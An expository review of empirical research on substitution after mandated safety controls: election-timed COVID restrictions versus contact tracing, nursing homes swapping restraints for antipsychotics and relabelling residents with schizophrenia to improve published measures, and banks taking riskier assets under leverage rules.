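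Leaders close to an election set looser rules mainly on staying at home, movement within the country and workplace closures. The estimated differences for school closures, cancelled public events and information campaigns were close to zero. Pulejo and Querubín conclude that leaders avoided the measures most likely to hurt the economy. The result for workplaces fits that explanation well, but the result for schools fits it less well, since many parents cannot work when their children are at home.

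### Whether tracing took the place of closures

The evidence so far shows that governments under electoral pressure did less. A leader who is busy campaigning might neglect the epidemic altogether, and so drop one measure without replacing it. To check, Pulejo and Querubín ran the same equation on six other responses: income support, debt relief, an index combining those two, other fiscal help, testing and contact tracing. Electoral pressure had no detectable effect on economic help or testing. They report "mild evidence" that it increased contact tracing, and suggest that these governments may have chosen a different mix of policies.

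That result is too weak to establish substitution. If six independent outcomes each had a 10% chance of producing a mild result by accident, the chance of at least one such result would be 47%. The real figure is somewhat lower because the outcomes overlap, but tracing was still one result among several in a check that Pulejo and Querubín designed to answer a different question. The Oxford tracker also scores tracing policy in broad categories, so a government can earn a high score by announcing a comprehensive programme even if its staff reach few contacts.

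The lack of an increase in testing is a further reason for doubt. Tracing normally starts from a positive test, so a government that expanded tracing without testing more people would still miss everyone infected by undiagnosed patients. A serious attempt to replace closures with tracing should therefore have increased both tracing and testing.

Even a strong result would not show that leaders eased closures because they had tracing. Showing this would require comparing them with leaders who also faced an election but had no working tracing system.

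Evidence from Italy points against substitution. Italy's regional governments run testing and tracing, and seven of the twenty regions elected new governments on 20 and 21 September 2020. The whole country voted in a referendum on the same days, but its campaign was very quiet. In *To vote, or not to vote?*, Cipullo and Le Moglie (2021) compared those seven regions with the other thirteen before and after the election campaign officially began. Tests fell by 8.3% in the seven regions relative to the others. Lower demand does not seem to have caused the drop, since people in the seven regions searched online for tests at least as often as people elsewhere.

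In October, the month after the vote, those seven regions traced the contacts of 77% of people who tested positive, compared with 93% in the other thirteen. By 8 October, only one of the seven had allowed private clinics to offer the standard laboratory test, compared with six of the thirteen. If regional politicians had wanted tracing to replace unpopular restrictions, they would probably have built it up before the election.

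With only twenty regions, the difference in tracing just misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.059). No comparable figures exist from before the campaign, so the seven regions may always have traced less. Their infections also rose faster during the campaign, which would have given tracers more work. Cipullo and Le Moglie take no position on whether politicians cut testing on purpose or officials worked less well while waiting to learn who would be in charge. Because restrictions had barely begun to differ between regions by mid-October, the study cannot show what politicians do when they can use both closures and tracing.

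Georgia is a clearer example of a government proposing to replace one safety measure with another, though it involved masks, not tracing. The government was reluctant to bring back large-scale restrictions before the parliamentary election of 31 October 2020. *The Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Georgia* reports that in October the prime minister said the political process came first, and that an election with masks and distancing would show the world that normal life could continue. He was offering individual precautions in place of closures. But the government did not apply preventive measures consistently during the campaign, so the replacement was only partly carried out.

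### Why other studies disagree

Two other international studies found looser rules near elections. In *Election Politics and Health Policy during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Murray, Parker and Wong (2020) averaged the Oxford score for each of 186 countries over the six months after its first case. They estimated that restrictions were 34% looser where a president or prime minister faced an election within three months of that case, and 23% looser where the election fell within six months. Only ten countries were in the first group and 23 in the second. The second group included Belarus, whose score of 8.9 was among the lowest in the world. Without Belarus, the group's average would rise only from 48.3 to 50.1, still well below the remaining countries' average of 62.8.

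Grechyna (2023), in *Elections and Policies*, used weekly data on 178 countries, 54 of which held a national election in the first year of the pandemic. She compared each country with itself at different distances from its election, after removing trends common to all countries and accounting for the number of COVID deaths. This avoids a weakness of the other two studies, in which a lasting difference between countries could look like an effect of the election. Restrictions eased gradually as the vote approached, while economic support did not change significantly. The easing occurred in poorer countries, less democratic countries, and countries where people trust each other less. Grechyna did not separate leaders who could run again from those who could not, reasoning that an outgoing leader may still want to help political allies.

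In the United States, by contrast, Murray and colleagues found that a governor's party explained the strictness of rules far better than the timing of elections did. States with Republican governors had rules about 10% looser, whether or not the governor faced voters in November 2020. Only 11 governorships were up for election that month, so the study could have missed a modest effect of timing. According to Grechyna's summary, Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2022), in *The Political Economy of Early Covid-19 Interventions in US States*, found that policy was stricter when an election was near, the opposite of the international pattern.

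Voters' priorities may explain much of the disagreement. Closures lose votes only where voters mind the economic damage more than the disease. International polls in 2020 tended to find that people worried more about the economy than the disease, yet in some Western European countries lockdowns raised support for the government in the short run. A leader there could have lost votes by being too lax, so wanting to win re-election would lead to stricter rules. This fits Grechyna's finding that the easing came from poor, less democratic and low-trust countries. It also fits the American results, if voters in a rich democracy judged governors by how firmly they handled the crisis. Many of the presidential systems that Pulejo and Querubín studied are in Africa, Latin America and Central Asia, so their sample leans towards the kinds of country where Grechyna found easing.

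Another explanation is timing. In a simple model by Murray and colleagues, voters care only about output on election day. A lockdown cuts output immediately but also delays illness. A leader who faces voters soon prefers no lockdown, because the output would be lost before the benefits arrived. A leader prefers a lockdown if the election falls when an unchecked epidemic would be keeping many people off work. If the election is even later, the leader again prefers no lockdown, because an unchecked epidemic would be over and the economy would have recovered.

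It is doubtful that American governors were in the middle period, which is where the model could reconcile the studies. Simulations in March 2020 suggested that an unchecked epidemic would last about six months, which puts a November election in the late period, when the model predicts looser rules. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction for late elections is fragile, since a leader who expected a vaccine might prefer to be strict. Because the predictions depend so much on what politicians expected, almost any result can fit the model unless researchers fix the dates of the three periods in advance.

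### Infections and deaths

Pulejo and Querubín also tested whether electoral pressure was related to the number of infected people per million, both a week after the first case and at the end of May, and found no significant relationship at either point. They ran the end-of-May test mainly to check that countries with and without electoral pressure faced similar epidemics, and it is poor evidence on whether looser restrictions did harm. Governments tighten rules when infections rise, which can hide the effect of the rules on infections. Official infection counts also depend on how many people a country tests. The data stop in May 2020, when seven of the countries had not yet reached one case per 100,000 people.

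Deaths are easier to count than infections, but governments can misreport them. *Elections and (mis)reporting of COVID-19 mortality* (Kpeli, Schulze and Zakharov, 2024) compared official COVID deaths in 94 countries in 2020 with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the average for 2017 to 2019. The 24 countries that expected a presidential election in the next two years reported more honestly than the others, although governments might be expected to misreport deaths before an election. The gap between excess and official deaths in these countries was smaller by 1.9% of a normal year's deaths.

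Kpeli and colleagues attribute the result to democracies, where voters may punish a government caught hiding deaths. In polls from 2020, people in democracies with more underreporting trusted their governments less. But the evidence that democracies differ from other countries is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. The difference is not significant with the main index of democracy (*p* = 0.35) and is borderline with another (*p* = 0.06). Elections may work differently in authoritarian states. Kpeli and colleagues cite a study of Russian regions that linked manipulated death figures to upcoming elections for governor. So official death figures could make governments near an election look worse than others in one country and better in another.

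Excess deaths avoid most of this problem, because they count every death whatever its recorded cause. Kpeli and colleagues estimated that excess deaths were higher in countries with an election coming, by 3.3% of a normal year's deaths, with a 95% interval from about −1% to +8%, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. The estimate covers every country with an election ahead, including those whose president could not run, and does not account for which restrictions or tracing programmes were in force.

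Elections can also spread the virus without any change in policy. The Czech Republic elects a third of its Senate at a time, and Palguta, Levínský and Škoda (*Do elections accelerate the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021) found that infections grew faster in the constituencies that held a Senate vote in October 2020. The difference appeared in the second and third weeks after the vote. In Italy, Cipullo and Le Moglie estimated that the regional campaigns raised new infections by 7% and the number of people in ordinary hospital wards by 24%. Italian rules capped outdoor concerts and sports events at 1,000 people but did not limit the size of political rallies. By one estimate, Georgia's election led to at least 100,000 extra cases and 1,250 extra deaths. A rise in deaths around an election may therefore come from the campaign, from looser restrictions or from both.

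National death counts cannot settle the question, so the effects of tracing and closures have to be judged separately. Fetzer and Graeber (2021), in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, studied a data error in England. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, a spreadsheet ran out of rows, and 15,841 positive cases did not reach the contact tracers promptly. According to *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, the working paper from the same project, these were 15% to 20% of all cases at the time. Some areas lost many more than others, so Fetzer and Graeber could compare otherwise similar areas almost as if tracing had been switched off at random. They estimated large effects. Graeber commented in a *Non-Technical Summary* that a good tracing system might matter even more than researchers had thought.

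Infected people still received their test results during those days, according to *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, another study of the same error. The accident therefore tests the value of reaching contacts promptly, not of an entire system of testing, tracing and isolation. However, a review of British measures, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, rated the evidence on whether tracing works as inconclusive. Twelve of the 13 studies it covered were modelling exercises, and the only natural experiment, which also concerned a failure of the tracing system, did not indicate an effect. An international review of 25 studies, *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population*, found significant reductions in some places and none, or conflicting results, in others.

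The estimates for England and Wales's tracing app are more favourable. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, another review, cites a study that used two methods to estimate how many cases and deaths the app prevented between late September and the end of December 2020. One method gave 284,000 cases and 4,200 deaths, and the other gave 594,000 cases and 8,700 deaths. National restrictions were also in force for part of that period, so these figures estimate the effect of adding the app to closures rather than replacing closures with it.

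The benefit of closures is also hard to isolate because people stay at home out of fear as well. Grechyna cites research in which movement fell more in regions with high social capital, both before and after lockdowns began, and other work suggesting that restrictions were more effective in democracies because more people complied. She also cites an argument that strict lockdowns were ill-suited to poor countries because their populations are younger and their hospitals can treat fewer patients. A five-point drop in the Oxford score could therefore lead to many deaths in one country and very few in another.

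Replacing some closures with contact tracing can leave transmission unchanged, even when replacing all of them would make cases grow rapidly. Suppose each infected person would infect 2.5 others if nobody did anything. Closures that prevent 65% of transmission reduce that number to 0.875, so 100 new cases shrink to about 51 after five rounds of infection. If the government replaces the closures with tracing that prevents 30% of transmission, the number falls only to 1.75, and 100 new cases grow to about 1,640 after five rounds. If it instead relaxes the closures until they prevent 50% and adds the tracing, each person infects 2.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.875 others, the same as under the stricter closures.

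The partial swap works only while tracing keeps its 30%, and tracing gets harder as cases rise. Spain and Italy relied on testing, tracing and isolation in the summer and early autumn of 2020 and failed to contain the second wave. De Nadai, Roomp and colleagues (2022) surveyed residents of both countries for *The impact of control and mitigation strategies during the second wave* and found that 40% had waited more than 48 hours for a test result. A delay of more than one day may be enough to make tracing ineffective. Closures help to prevent such delays by keeping cases few enough for laboratories and tracers to handle, so a government that relaxes closures too far also weakens the tracing meant to replace them.

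## Nursing homes: physical restraints and sedating drugs

American nursing homes file a standard assessment of each resident with the government that records any restraints and drugs used, so researchers can check whether one practice rose as another fell. These data are more detailed than those in the pandemic studies, which had only broad scores for contact tracing.

Nursing homes long used belts, vests and chairs with fixed trays to keep confused residents from getting up. Staff did this mainly to protect residents, according to *Physical restraint use among nursing home residents*, although they also restrained people who were agitated or aggressive. Sedating drugs serve much the same purposes, because a drowsy resident is less likely to wander off or hit somebody. These drugs are mostly antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia and homes also give to people with dementia.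 Both methods take less staff time than sitting with a restless resident.

The mandated control in this case is a 1987 federal statute that limited restraints, and the alternative measure is antipsychotics. The statute gave residents the right not to be restrained, physically or with drugs, for discipline or the convenience of staff. According to Justice in Aging (2023), a legal advocacy group, a congressional committee had reported in 1987 that homes were using drugs for staff convenience. LTCCC (2018), which campaigns for nursing-home residents, reports that the share of residents in restraints fell from 21.1% in 1991 to 5% in 2007 and 1% in 2016. Antipsychotic use, which the rules also covered, fell too in the first decade, according to the review *Mental Illness and Nursing Home Reform*.

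### Publishing one practice and not the other

In 2002 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees nursing homes, opened a website called Nursing Home Compare. It was meant to get homes to improve their care to protect their market share. Families choosing a home could look up its restraint rate there, but they could not look up its use of antipsychotics until 2012.

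Families seem to have responded only slightly to the scores, but managers paid attention. In a 2004 survey described in *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality*, 80% of the administrators who responded had looked at their first report card, presumably expecting that others would too. Fewer than half of those contacted responded, and those who did were probably more interested in the scores than the rest.

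In *The Effects of Public Reporting on Physical Restraints and Antipsychotic Use*, Konetzka, Brauner and colleagues (2014) tested whether homes replaced restraints with drugs. They followed 809,645 residents with severe cognitive impairment in 4,258 homes from 1999 to 2008. The homes were in six large states with about a fifth of the country's nursing-home residents. Small homes did not have to publish their figures, so they served as the comparison group.

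| Change in share of residents, percentage points | Homes that published | Exempt homes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical restraints | −8.3 | −3.3 | −5.0 |
| Antipsychotics | +4.5 | +2.9 | +1.6 |

Konetzka and colleagues attribute about 36% of the increase in antipsychotic use to public reporting, or 1.6 points of the 4.5-point rise. For every ten residents whom reporting kept out of restraints, about three more residents were on antipsychotics.

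The timing is consistent with homes replacing restraints with drugs. The trade publication McKnight's reported that antipsychotic prescribing rose between 2002 and 2005 in homes that published their restraint rates, with no comparable increase in homes exempt from publishing them. In 2005 the Food and Drug Administration put its most serious warning on the use of these drugs in patients with dementia.

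The study is good evidence that public reporting increased antipsychotic use, but somewhat weaker evidence that the drugs replaced restraints. The method assumes that exempt and reporting homes would have changed by the same amount without reporting, but exempt homes were small, and small homes may differ in their staff and residents. The report cards also covered other matters, such as pain, and homes might have changed their prescribing to improve those scores. The figures are group averages, so they don't show that the people released from restraints were the people who got the drugs. Every home could prescribe antipsychotics, so the study had no comparison group that faced the same publicity but couldn't use the drugs.

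Even so, few other explanations fit the fact that restraint use fell faster and drug use rose faster in the same homes after the same date. The most plausible explanation is that homes substituted drugs for restraints, though this accounts for less than half of the rise in prescribing.

### From antipsychotics to other drugs

In 2012 CMS began the National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes, a campaign that combined staff training with tougher inspections. CMS also started publishing each home's antipsychotic rate, and in 2015 it added that rate to the formula for the home's overall five-star score. According to CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*, the share of long-stay residents on antipsychotics fell from 23.9% at the end of 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025. Nearly all of that fall had happened by 2019.

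Families could now look up a nursing home's use of antipsychotics, but not its use of other sedating drugs. *Association of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' National Partnership* (Maust, Kim and colleagues, 2018) examined prescriptions from 2009 to 2014 for about 637,000 people in long-term care and found that use of mood stabilisers, a group that includes several epilepsy drugs, went up. ECRI's *Dementia Care* (2018), a summary for care providers, notes that no high-quality evidence supports using these drugs to treat the symptoms of dementia.

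But Maust and colleagues also found that antipsychotic use was already falling before the campaign and did not fall faster afterwards. This weakens both the government's claim to have caused the decline and the simplest account of substitution, in which the campaign led homes to replace one drug with another.

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found a similar pattern over a longer period in *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022). Between 2011 and 2019, the share of long-stay residents aged 65 and over who were prescribed an antipsychotic fell from 31% to 22%, while the share prescribed an anticonvulsant, or epilepsy drug, rose from 28% to 40%. The share prescribed any psychotropic drug (one that affects mood, thinking or behaviour) stayed at about 80%, and the inspector general concluded that use had shifted from one category to another.

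The steady 80% is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because it is the share of residents taking at least one drug from any of 19 categories. A resident whose doctor stops her antipsychotic without replacing it still counts towards the 80% if she stays on an antidepressant. The share could therefore have stayed level even if doctors had not switched anyone to another drug.

The rise in anticonvulsants is stronger evidence of switching, but their use rose by 12 percentage points while antipsychotic use fell by 9, so one-for-one switching could explain at most three-quarters of the rise. Doctors also prescribe anticonvulsants for pain, including nerve pain. HHS OIG did not review medical records, and Medicare's prescription claims do not give the reason for a prescription. HHS OIG asked CMS to require a diagnosis on each claim, and CMS refused.

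In 2019, 81% of residents had psychotropic prescriptions in homes where registered nurses worked 15 minutes or less per resident per day, compared with 75% in homes where they worked more than an hour. Homes with few nurses may be using sedating drugs to make up for the shortage, although the gap is modest and the two groups of homes may have different residents.

A second switch, from antipsychotics to anticonvulsants, is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the first. Konetzka and colleagues compared homes under pressure with exempt homes, whereas the later figures are mostly national trends.

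### New diagnoses for the same patients

A home could also improve its published antipsychotic rate without changing anybody's treatment. CMS left residents out of the measure if the home reported that they had schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, since antipsychotics may be appropriate for those conditions. Until 2026, CMS relied on the home's own report of the diagnosis. If ten of a home's 50 residents take antipsychotics, its rate is 20%. If the home reports that five of the ten have schizophrenia, the rate falls to five out of 45, or 11%.

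This is relabelling. Unlike switching drugs, it involves no alternative measure and changes only the home's paperwork, not what pharmacies dispense.

Schizophrenia usually begins in the teens or early adulthood and rarely in old age. Yet according to McKnight's, Winter and colleagues found that the exempting diagnoses began rising in 2012 among residents on antipsychotics, at nearly three times the rate for long-stay residents in general. HHS OIG compared the homes' reports with Medicare's treatment records. In 2015, homes reported schizophrenia in 6,465 residents who had no matching diagnosis in that year's records or the previous year's. By 2019 there were 19,009 such residents, more than three-quarters of whom had a prescription for an antipsychotic. One home with the top rating of five stars reported schizophrenia in 36 residents, but Medicare's records supported the diagnosis for three.

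A missing record doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, because a resident with long-standing schizophrenia might go two years without treatment billed under that diagnosis. But it is hard to see why the number of such residents would triple in four years.

Staff testimony removes much of the remaining doubt about motive. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) draws on 40 inspection reports from 2018 to 2021. One director of nursing told inspectors, "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures." At another home, the published antipsychotic rate fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added the diagnosis. Employees at some homes described this practice as company policy. At two homes, company officials had told staff to record schizophrenia for any resident on antipsychotics who had one of the more than 200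 conditions under a "schizophrenia umbrella," which included alcoholism and epilepsy. Some homes also "corrected" accurate assessments they had already sent to CMS.

These statements are the most direct evidence of pressure in the nursing-home case, but not all of the pressure came from the market. Some medical directors said they wanted to satisfy the pharmacists who must review each resident's drugs monthly, or to avoid a citation from inspectors. The 40 reports cannot be used to estimate how common the practice was, because the inspector general selected them partly for citations about inappropriate antipsychotic use.

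### How much of the decline was real

Relabelling cannot explain the whole fall in antipsychotic use. Prescription claims record a drug regardless of the diagnosis the home reports, and in HHS OIG's claims data the share of residents on antipsychotics fell by 29% between 2011 and 2019 (from 31% to 22%). The published measure fell by about 40% over the same years. Some of that gap may arise because the claims covered a whole year, while the published measure covered only the seven days before each assessment.

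CMS has since changed the measure, which allows a second check on the decline. According to its *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), CMS now adds insurance claims to the homes' own reports and accepts an exempting diagnosis only if claims support it. The national rate was 14.64% by the old method and 16.98% by the new one. If the 2011 figure of 23.9% was accurate, the new rate again implies a decline of about 29%. The true decline was probably larger, because homes may have underreported antipsychotic use in 2011 too, and the new method counts prescriptions filled at any time in a quarter, which raises the rate even at homes that report accurately.

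Underreporting was a separate problem from relabelling, and *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* documents both.

A defender of the campaign can therefore argue that most of the published improvement was a real reduction in antipsychotic prescribing. *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes Campaign* (Crystal, Jarrín and colleagues, 2020) treats the decline as a response to the combined effort of federal agencies, states and individual homes, and tries to identify which initiatives worked. Some states cut their rates by more than 60%. Many residents also plausibly needed no replacement drug. According to *A consensus guideline for antipsychotic drug use for dementia in care homes*, doctors can usually withdraw antipsychotics without the symptoms returning, although a small proportion of patients relapse.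 But the decline had started before 2012, so the campaign can't have caused all of it.

CMS published the new measure on the government's website on 28 January 2026, three months later than planned. The January figures wrongly included some residents with a history of schizophrenia, an error CMS corrected in April, according to *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide* (2026), a notice from the industry association AHCA/NCAL. Because of incomplete data, CMS also mistakenly counted some hospice patients, who made up about 2% of the residents in the measure for the first quarter of 2026. The corrected figures are due on 28 October 2026, according to AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* (2026). CMS expected neither error to change ratings much.

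Checking diagnoses against claims makes relabelling harder, but a doctor willing to record a false diagnosis could presumably bill for it too. Provider's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure* already advises homes to have doctors review diagnoses such as schizophrenia during visits so that those diagnoses can go on the claim. The measure still covers only antipsychotics, so a home can improve its score by switching a resident to an anticonvulsant. CMS sets the scoring thresholds by dividing homes into ten equal groups, so a tenth of homes will start in the bottom group however low the national rate is. This gives each home a reason to keep its rate below its rivals'.

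Project PAUSE, a coalition of national health organisations, urged the government to remove the measure from the star ratings, arguing that it doesn't work and gets in the way of care suited to the individual. For example, according to Provider, if a hospital starts a resident on an antipsychotic and the pharmacy fills the prescription after she returns, she counts against the home for that quarter even if the staff never give her the drug.

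### Falls, fractures and deaths

This evidence does not show whether residents were safer. Konetzka and colleagues measured treatments, not injuries or deaths, and the inspector general did not assess whether the prescriptions were medically necessary. The best available approach is to compare the known risks of each treatment.

Restraints appear to have been a poor safety measure. *Physical restraint use among nursing home residents* cites research that casts doubt on whether they prevent falls and injuries, and other research that links them to infections, pressure sores and death. *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use* (Huizing, Hamers and colleagues, 2006) also describes growing evidence that restraints are ineffective and harmful. If so, homes could have made residents better off by removing many restraints without replacing them.

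According to the consensus guideline, antipsychotics modestly reduce aggression and psychosis over 12 weeks, but they cause sedation and falls, raise the risk of stroke and pneumonia, and make the risk of death 1.5 to 1.7 times as high. Research reported in Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, also found more fractures, heart attacks and kidney injuries. A home that stops using belts meant to prevent falls may therefore be turning to a drug that increases the risk of falling.

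*Physical Restraint and Antipsychotic Medication Use Among Nursing Home Residents With Dementia* compared the two treatments directly in 532 residents of 57 homes over six months. Residents in restraints were more likely to decline physically and mentally than residents who received only antipsychotics, and those who had both were at the highest risk. On that evidence, the switch after 2002 may have been an improvement. But staff may restrain the residents who are already declining fastest, and the outcomes did not include death, which is the main worry with antipsychotics.

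Among 1,000 severely impaired residents, Konetzka and colleagues' estimates imply 50 fewer people in restraints and 16 more on antipsychotics. If 3% of such residents would die within three months without the drug, and the drug multiplies their risk by 1.6, to 4.8%, the extra prescriptions would cause roughly 0.3 deaths over three months. Releasing the 50 people from restraints would offset those deaths if it cut each person's risk of dying by about 0.6 percentage points over the same period. An effect that small is plausible, but the evidence on restraints is too weak to confirm it.

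It is impossible to estimate, even roughly, whether the later move towards anticonvulsants helped residents. Several of these drugs have FDA warnings about dangers such as liver failure, loss of vision and suicidal behaviour. A 2024 research plan, *Prescribing Trends and Associated Outcomes of Antiepileptic Drugs and Other Psychotropic Medications*, proposes to study outcomes for nursing-home residents who take them. The switch helped if anticonvulsants are safer than antipsychotics for people with dementia, but it did harm if they are equally dangerous and do less for the symptoms.

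Relabelling residents as having schizophrenia harms them and brings them no benefit. HHS OIG found that staff sometimes attributed symptoms of an infection to schizophrenia before anyone had properly assessed the resident. Residents with dementia missed out on non-drug care because their records listed the wrong illness, and families often did not know about the new diagnosis.

Some of the harm may also have moved out of nursing homes. Konetzka and colleagues warned that if the government published both restraint and antipsychotic rates, homes might refuse people with dementia whose behaviour is difficult, or send more of them to hospital. A home that turns such a person away improves both published rates, and its record does not include any fall that person then has at home or in hospital.

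## Banks: capital limits and riskier assets

The nursing-home studies counted treatments rather than injuries. Economists can measure harm more directly in banking, because bank failures and government rescues are public and can be compared with the banks' accounts.

A bank funds its loans and bonds with deposits, other borrowing, and *capital*, which is the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. Shareholders bear losses first, so depositors are safe until losses exceed the capital. A bank can therefore protect depositors by holding more capital or by choosing safer assets. Regulators require capital, which makes it the mandated control, but they leave the choice of assets largely to the bank. The concern is that a bank forced to hold more capital will choose riskier assets.

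### Two capital rules

A *risk-weighted rule* gives each type of asset a weight based on its risk and requires a bank to have capital equal to a percentage of the weighted total. A *leverage rule* requires capital in proportion to total assets, whatever their risk.

Suppose a bank has £90 million in government bonds with a risk weight of zero and £10 million in business loans with a risk weight of 100%. Its average risk weight is 10%, so an 8% risk-weighted rule requires £0.8 million of capital. A 3% leverage rule requires £3 million. If both rules apply, the bank must meet the higher figure.

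Under the risk-weighted rule alone, the bank needs another £80,000 of capital for every £1 million it moves from bonds to loans. Once it holds £3 million of capital, it can make such moves without adding more, so the extra capital takes the place of cautious lending. This holds until loans reach £37.5 million, when the bank's average risk weight is 37.5% and the risk-weighted rule also requires £3 million.

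| Situation | Loans | Capital | Loan losses the bank can survive | Shortfall if loans lose 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted rule only | £10m | £0.8m | 8% | £1.2m |
| Both rules, same assets | £10m | £3m | 30% | None |
| Both rules, moderate shift | £20m | £3m | 15% | £1m |
| Both rules, maximum shift | £37.5m | £3m | 8% | £4.5m |

Even after the maximum shift, the bank can survive the same 8% loss on its loans as before, because the risk-weighted rule still applies. But if loans lose 20%, depositors or their insurer face a much larger shortfall than before the shift. The extra capital also covers losses on the supposedly safe bonds. A 1% fall in their value would wipe out the bank's original £0.8 million of capital, but £3 million would absorb it.

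*Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) recounts how American regulators have changed these rules more than once. They introduced a leverage rule in 1981. In 1987 Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve chairman, told Congress that it had encouraged some banks to cut back on low-risk assets, and regulators replaced it with risk weights a few years later. After the 2008 financial crisis, there was evidence that large banks using their own risk estimates had exaggerated how well capitalised they were. Regulators then brought back a leverage rule for the largest banks, alongside the risk-weighted one.

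Little data supported Volcker's complaint. The only test from that period compared 24 banks that were short of capital under the 1981 rule with 75 that were not, and found no difference in how their risk changed. But the rule seldom required more capital than banks already held, so it gave them little reason to change their assets.

### European banks after 2009

Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, modelled a bank that divides its money between a safer and a riskier asset. Insured depositors accept a low return because they will get their money back even if the bank fails. Shareholders demand a higher return, so the bank holds as little capital as the rules allow. Under a risk-weighted rule, the bank must replace some cheap deposits with expensive capital when it shifts money into the riskier asset. If a leverage rule requires more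 capital than the risk-weighted rule, that shift no longer raises the bank's capital requirement, so the bank takes more risk.

More capital also gives a bank's owners a reason to be careful. The bank survives some shocks that would otherwise have ruined it, so its owners bear losses that would have fallen on the deposit insurer. This effect is usually too small to stop risk-taking from rising. With the paper's illustrative numbers, risk-taking rises as long as shareholders demand a return at least 0.31 percentage points above what depositors get.

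The model predicts that banks will take more risk but will be no more likely to fail. Acosta Smith and colleagues tested this on 655 banks in the European Union from 2005 to 2014. In December 2009 the Basel Committee, an international body of bank regulators, proposed a leverage rule, and 3% later became the minimum. The study compared banks below 3% with banks above it. Before 2010, risk weights changed by similar amounts in both groups. Afterwards, the banks below 3% raised their average risk weight by about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. The average risk weight across the whole sample was about 50%.

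Banks further below the minimum increased their risk more, as one would expect if the leverage rule caused the shift. The estimates imply a rise of 3.4 points for a bank with capital of 1.5% of its assets and 1.1 points for a bank at 2.5%. Banks below the minimum also raised their capital by about 0.4 to 1.1% of assets more than they otherwise would have. The share of banks below 3% fell from 17% in 2009 to 7% in 2014.

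Acosta Smith and colleagues weighed the two changes against each other using 252 cases of distress, including defaults, state rescues and forced mergers. In their simplest model, one more percentage point of capital is associated with 40% lower odds of distress in the following year. (The paper gives 51% because it reads a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage.) One more point of average risk weight raises the odds by less than 4%. A point of capital would therefore offset about 15 points of extra risk weight, far more than the banks added.

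The study then simulated what would happen if every bank below 3% rose to the minimum.

| Assumed rise in average risk weight | Change in probability of distress |
|---|---|
| 2 points, near the middle of the estimates | −86% |
| 6 points, three times as much | −69% |
| The most possible before the risk-weighted rule requires more capital | −48% |

An 86% fall would lower a bank's chance of distress from 2% to 0.28%. The last result is only weakly significant. The gain is also less certain for banks that start with more capital. For banks that start with capital between 3% and 4%, a 4% minimum cuts the probability of distress by 69% if risk weights rise by two points. If risk weights rise by six points, the estimated cut is 29% and is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

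These simulated figures probably overstate the benefit of capital. Losses use up a troubled bank's capital, so the link between low capital and distress may partly reflect trouble causing low capital. Acosta Smith and colleagues measured capital a year before the distress and allowed for bad loans and profits, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Still, the estimated benefit is so much larger than the estimated harm that the conclusion would reverse only if the benefit were badly overstated.

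### American banks and riskier securities

The American results are less favourable. Choi, Holcomb and Morgan compared the 15 banks covered by the new US leverage rule with the 18 next largest, which faced most of the same post-crisis reforms. Regulators settled the rule's terms in September 2014, and it took effect in 2018. The economists used confidential regulatory filings that list every security the banks held, and could find yields for about two-fifths of the holdings by value. A yield is the annual return that investors demand, and it is generally higher for riskier securities.

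After September 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by 0.43 percentage points relative to the uncovered banks. The covered banks closest to or below the new minimum also increased their holdings of high-yield securities by about 8% relative to the uncovered banks, so they were buying riskier securities, not just selling safe ones. Their loans did not become riskier. *Leverage Ratio Arbitrage All Over Again* (2020), the economists' summary for general readers on Liberty Street Economics, suggests that a bank can add a chosen amount of risk more cheaply and predictably by buying securities than by finding new borrowers.

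Two findings make it less certain that the leverage rule caused these changes. First, average yields rose about as much at covered banks with plenty of capital as at those with little, although the rule put less pressure on the better-capitalized banks. Second, covered banks are by definition larger, and the shift in average risk weights disappeared when the analysis allowed the relationship between size and risk to change after 2014. The increase in holdings of high-yield securities remained after this adjustment, so it is the better evidence for substitution.

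The most constrained banks raised their capital by 1.26% of assets relative to banks the rule didn't cover, but it is unclear whether they became safer. For the covered banks as a group, two of Choi and colleagues' five measures of risk rose relative to other banks: the cost of insuring their debt against default, and the probability, implied by option prices, that their shares would halve in value within a year. The other three, one based on the banks' accounts and two on share-price volatility, did not change significantly. The most constrained banks' share prices did become less volatile. Choi and colleagues judged the rule only partially effective because it reduced borrowing without seeming to reduce the risk of default.

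### Risk that the ratios miss

Both studies depend partly on regulators' risk weights, which can stay the same when a bank takes more risk. If all mortgages have the same weight, for example, a loan of five times the borrower's income needs no more capital per dollar lent than one of twice the income.

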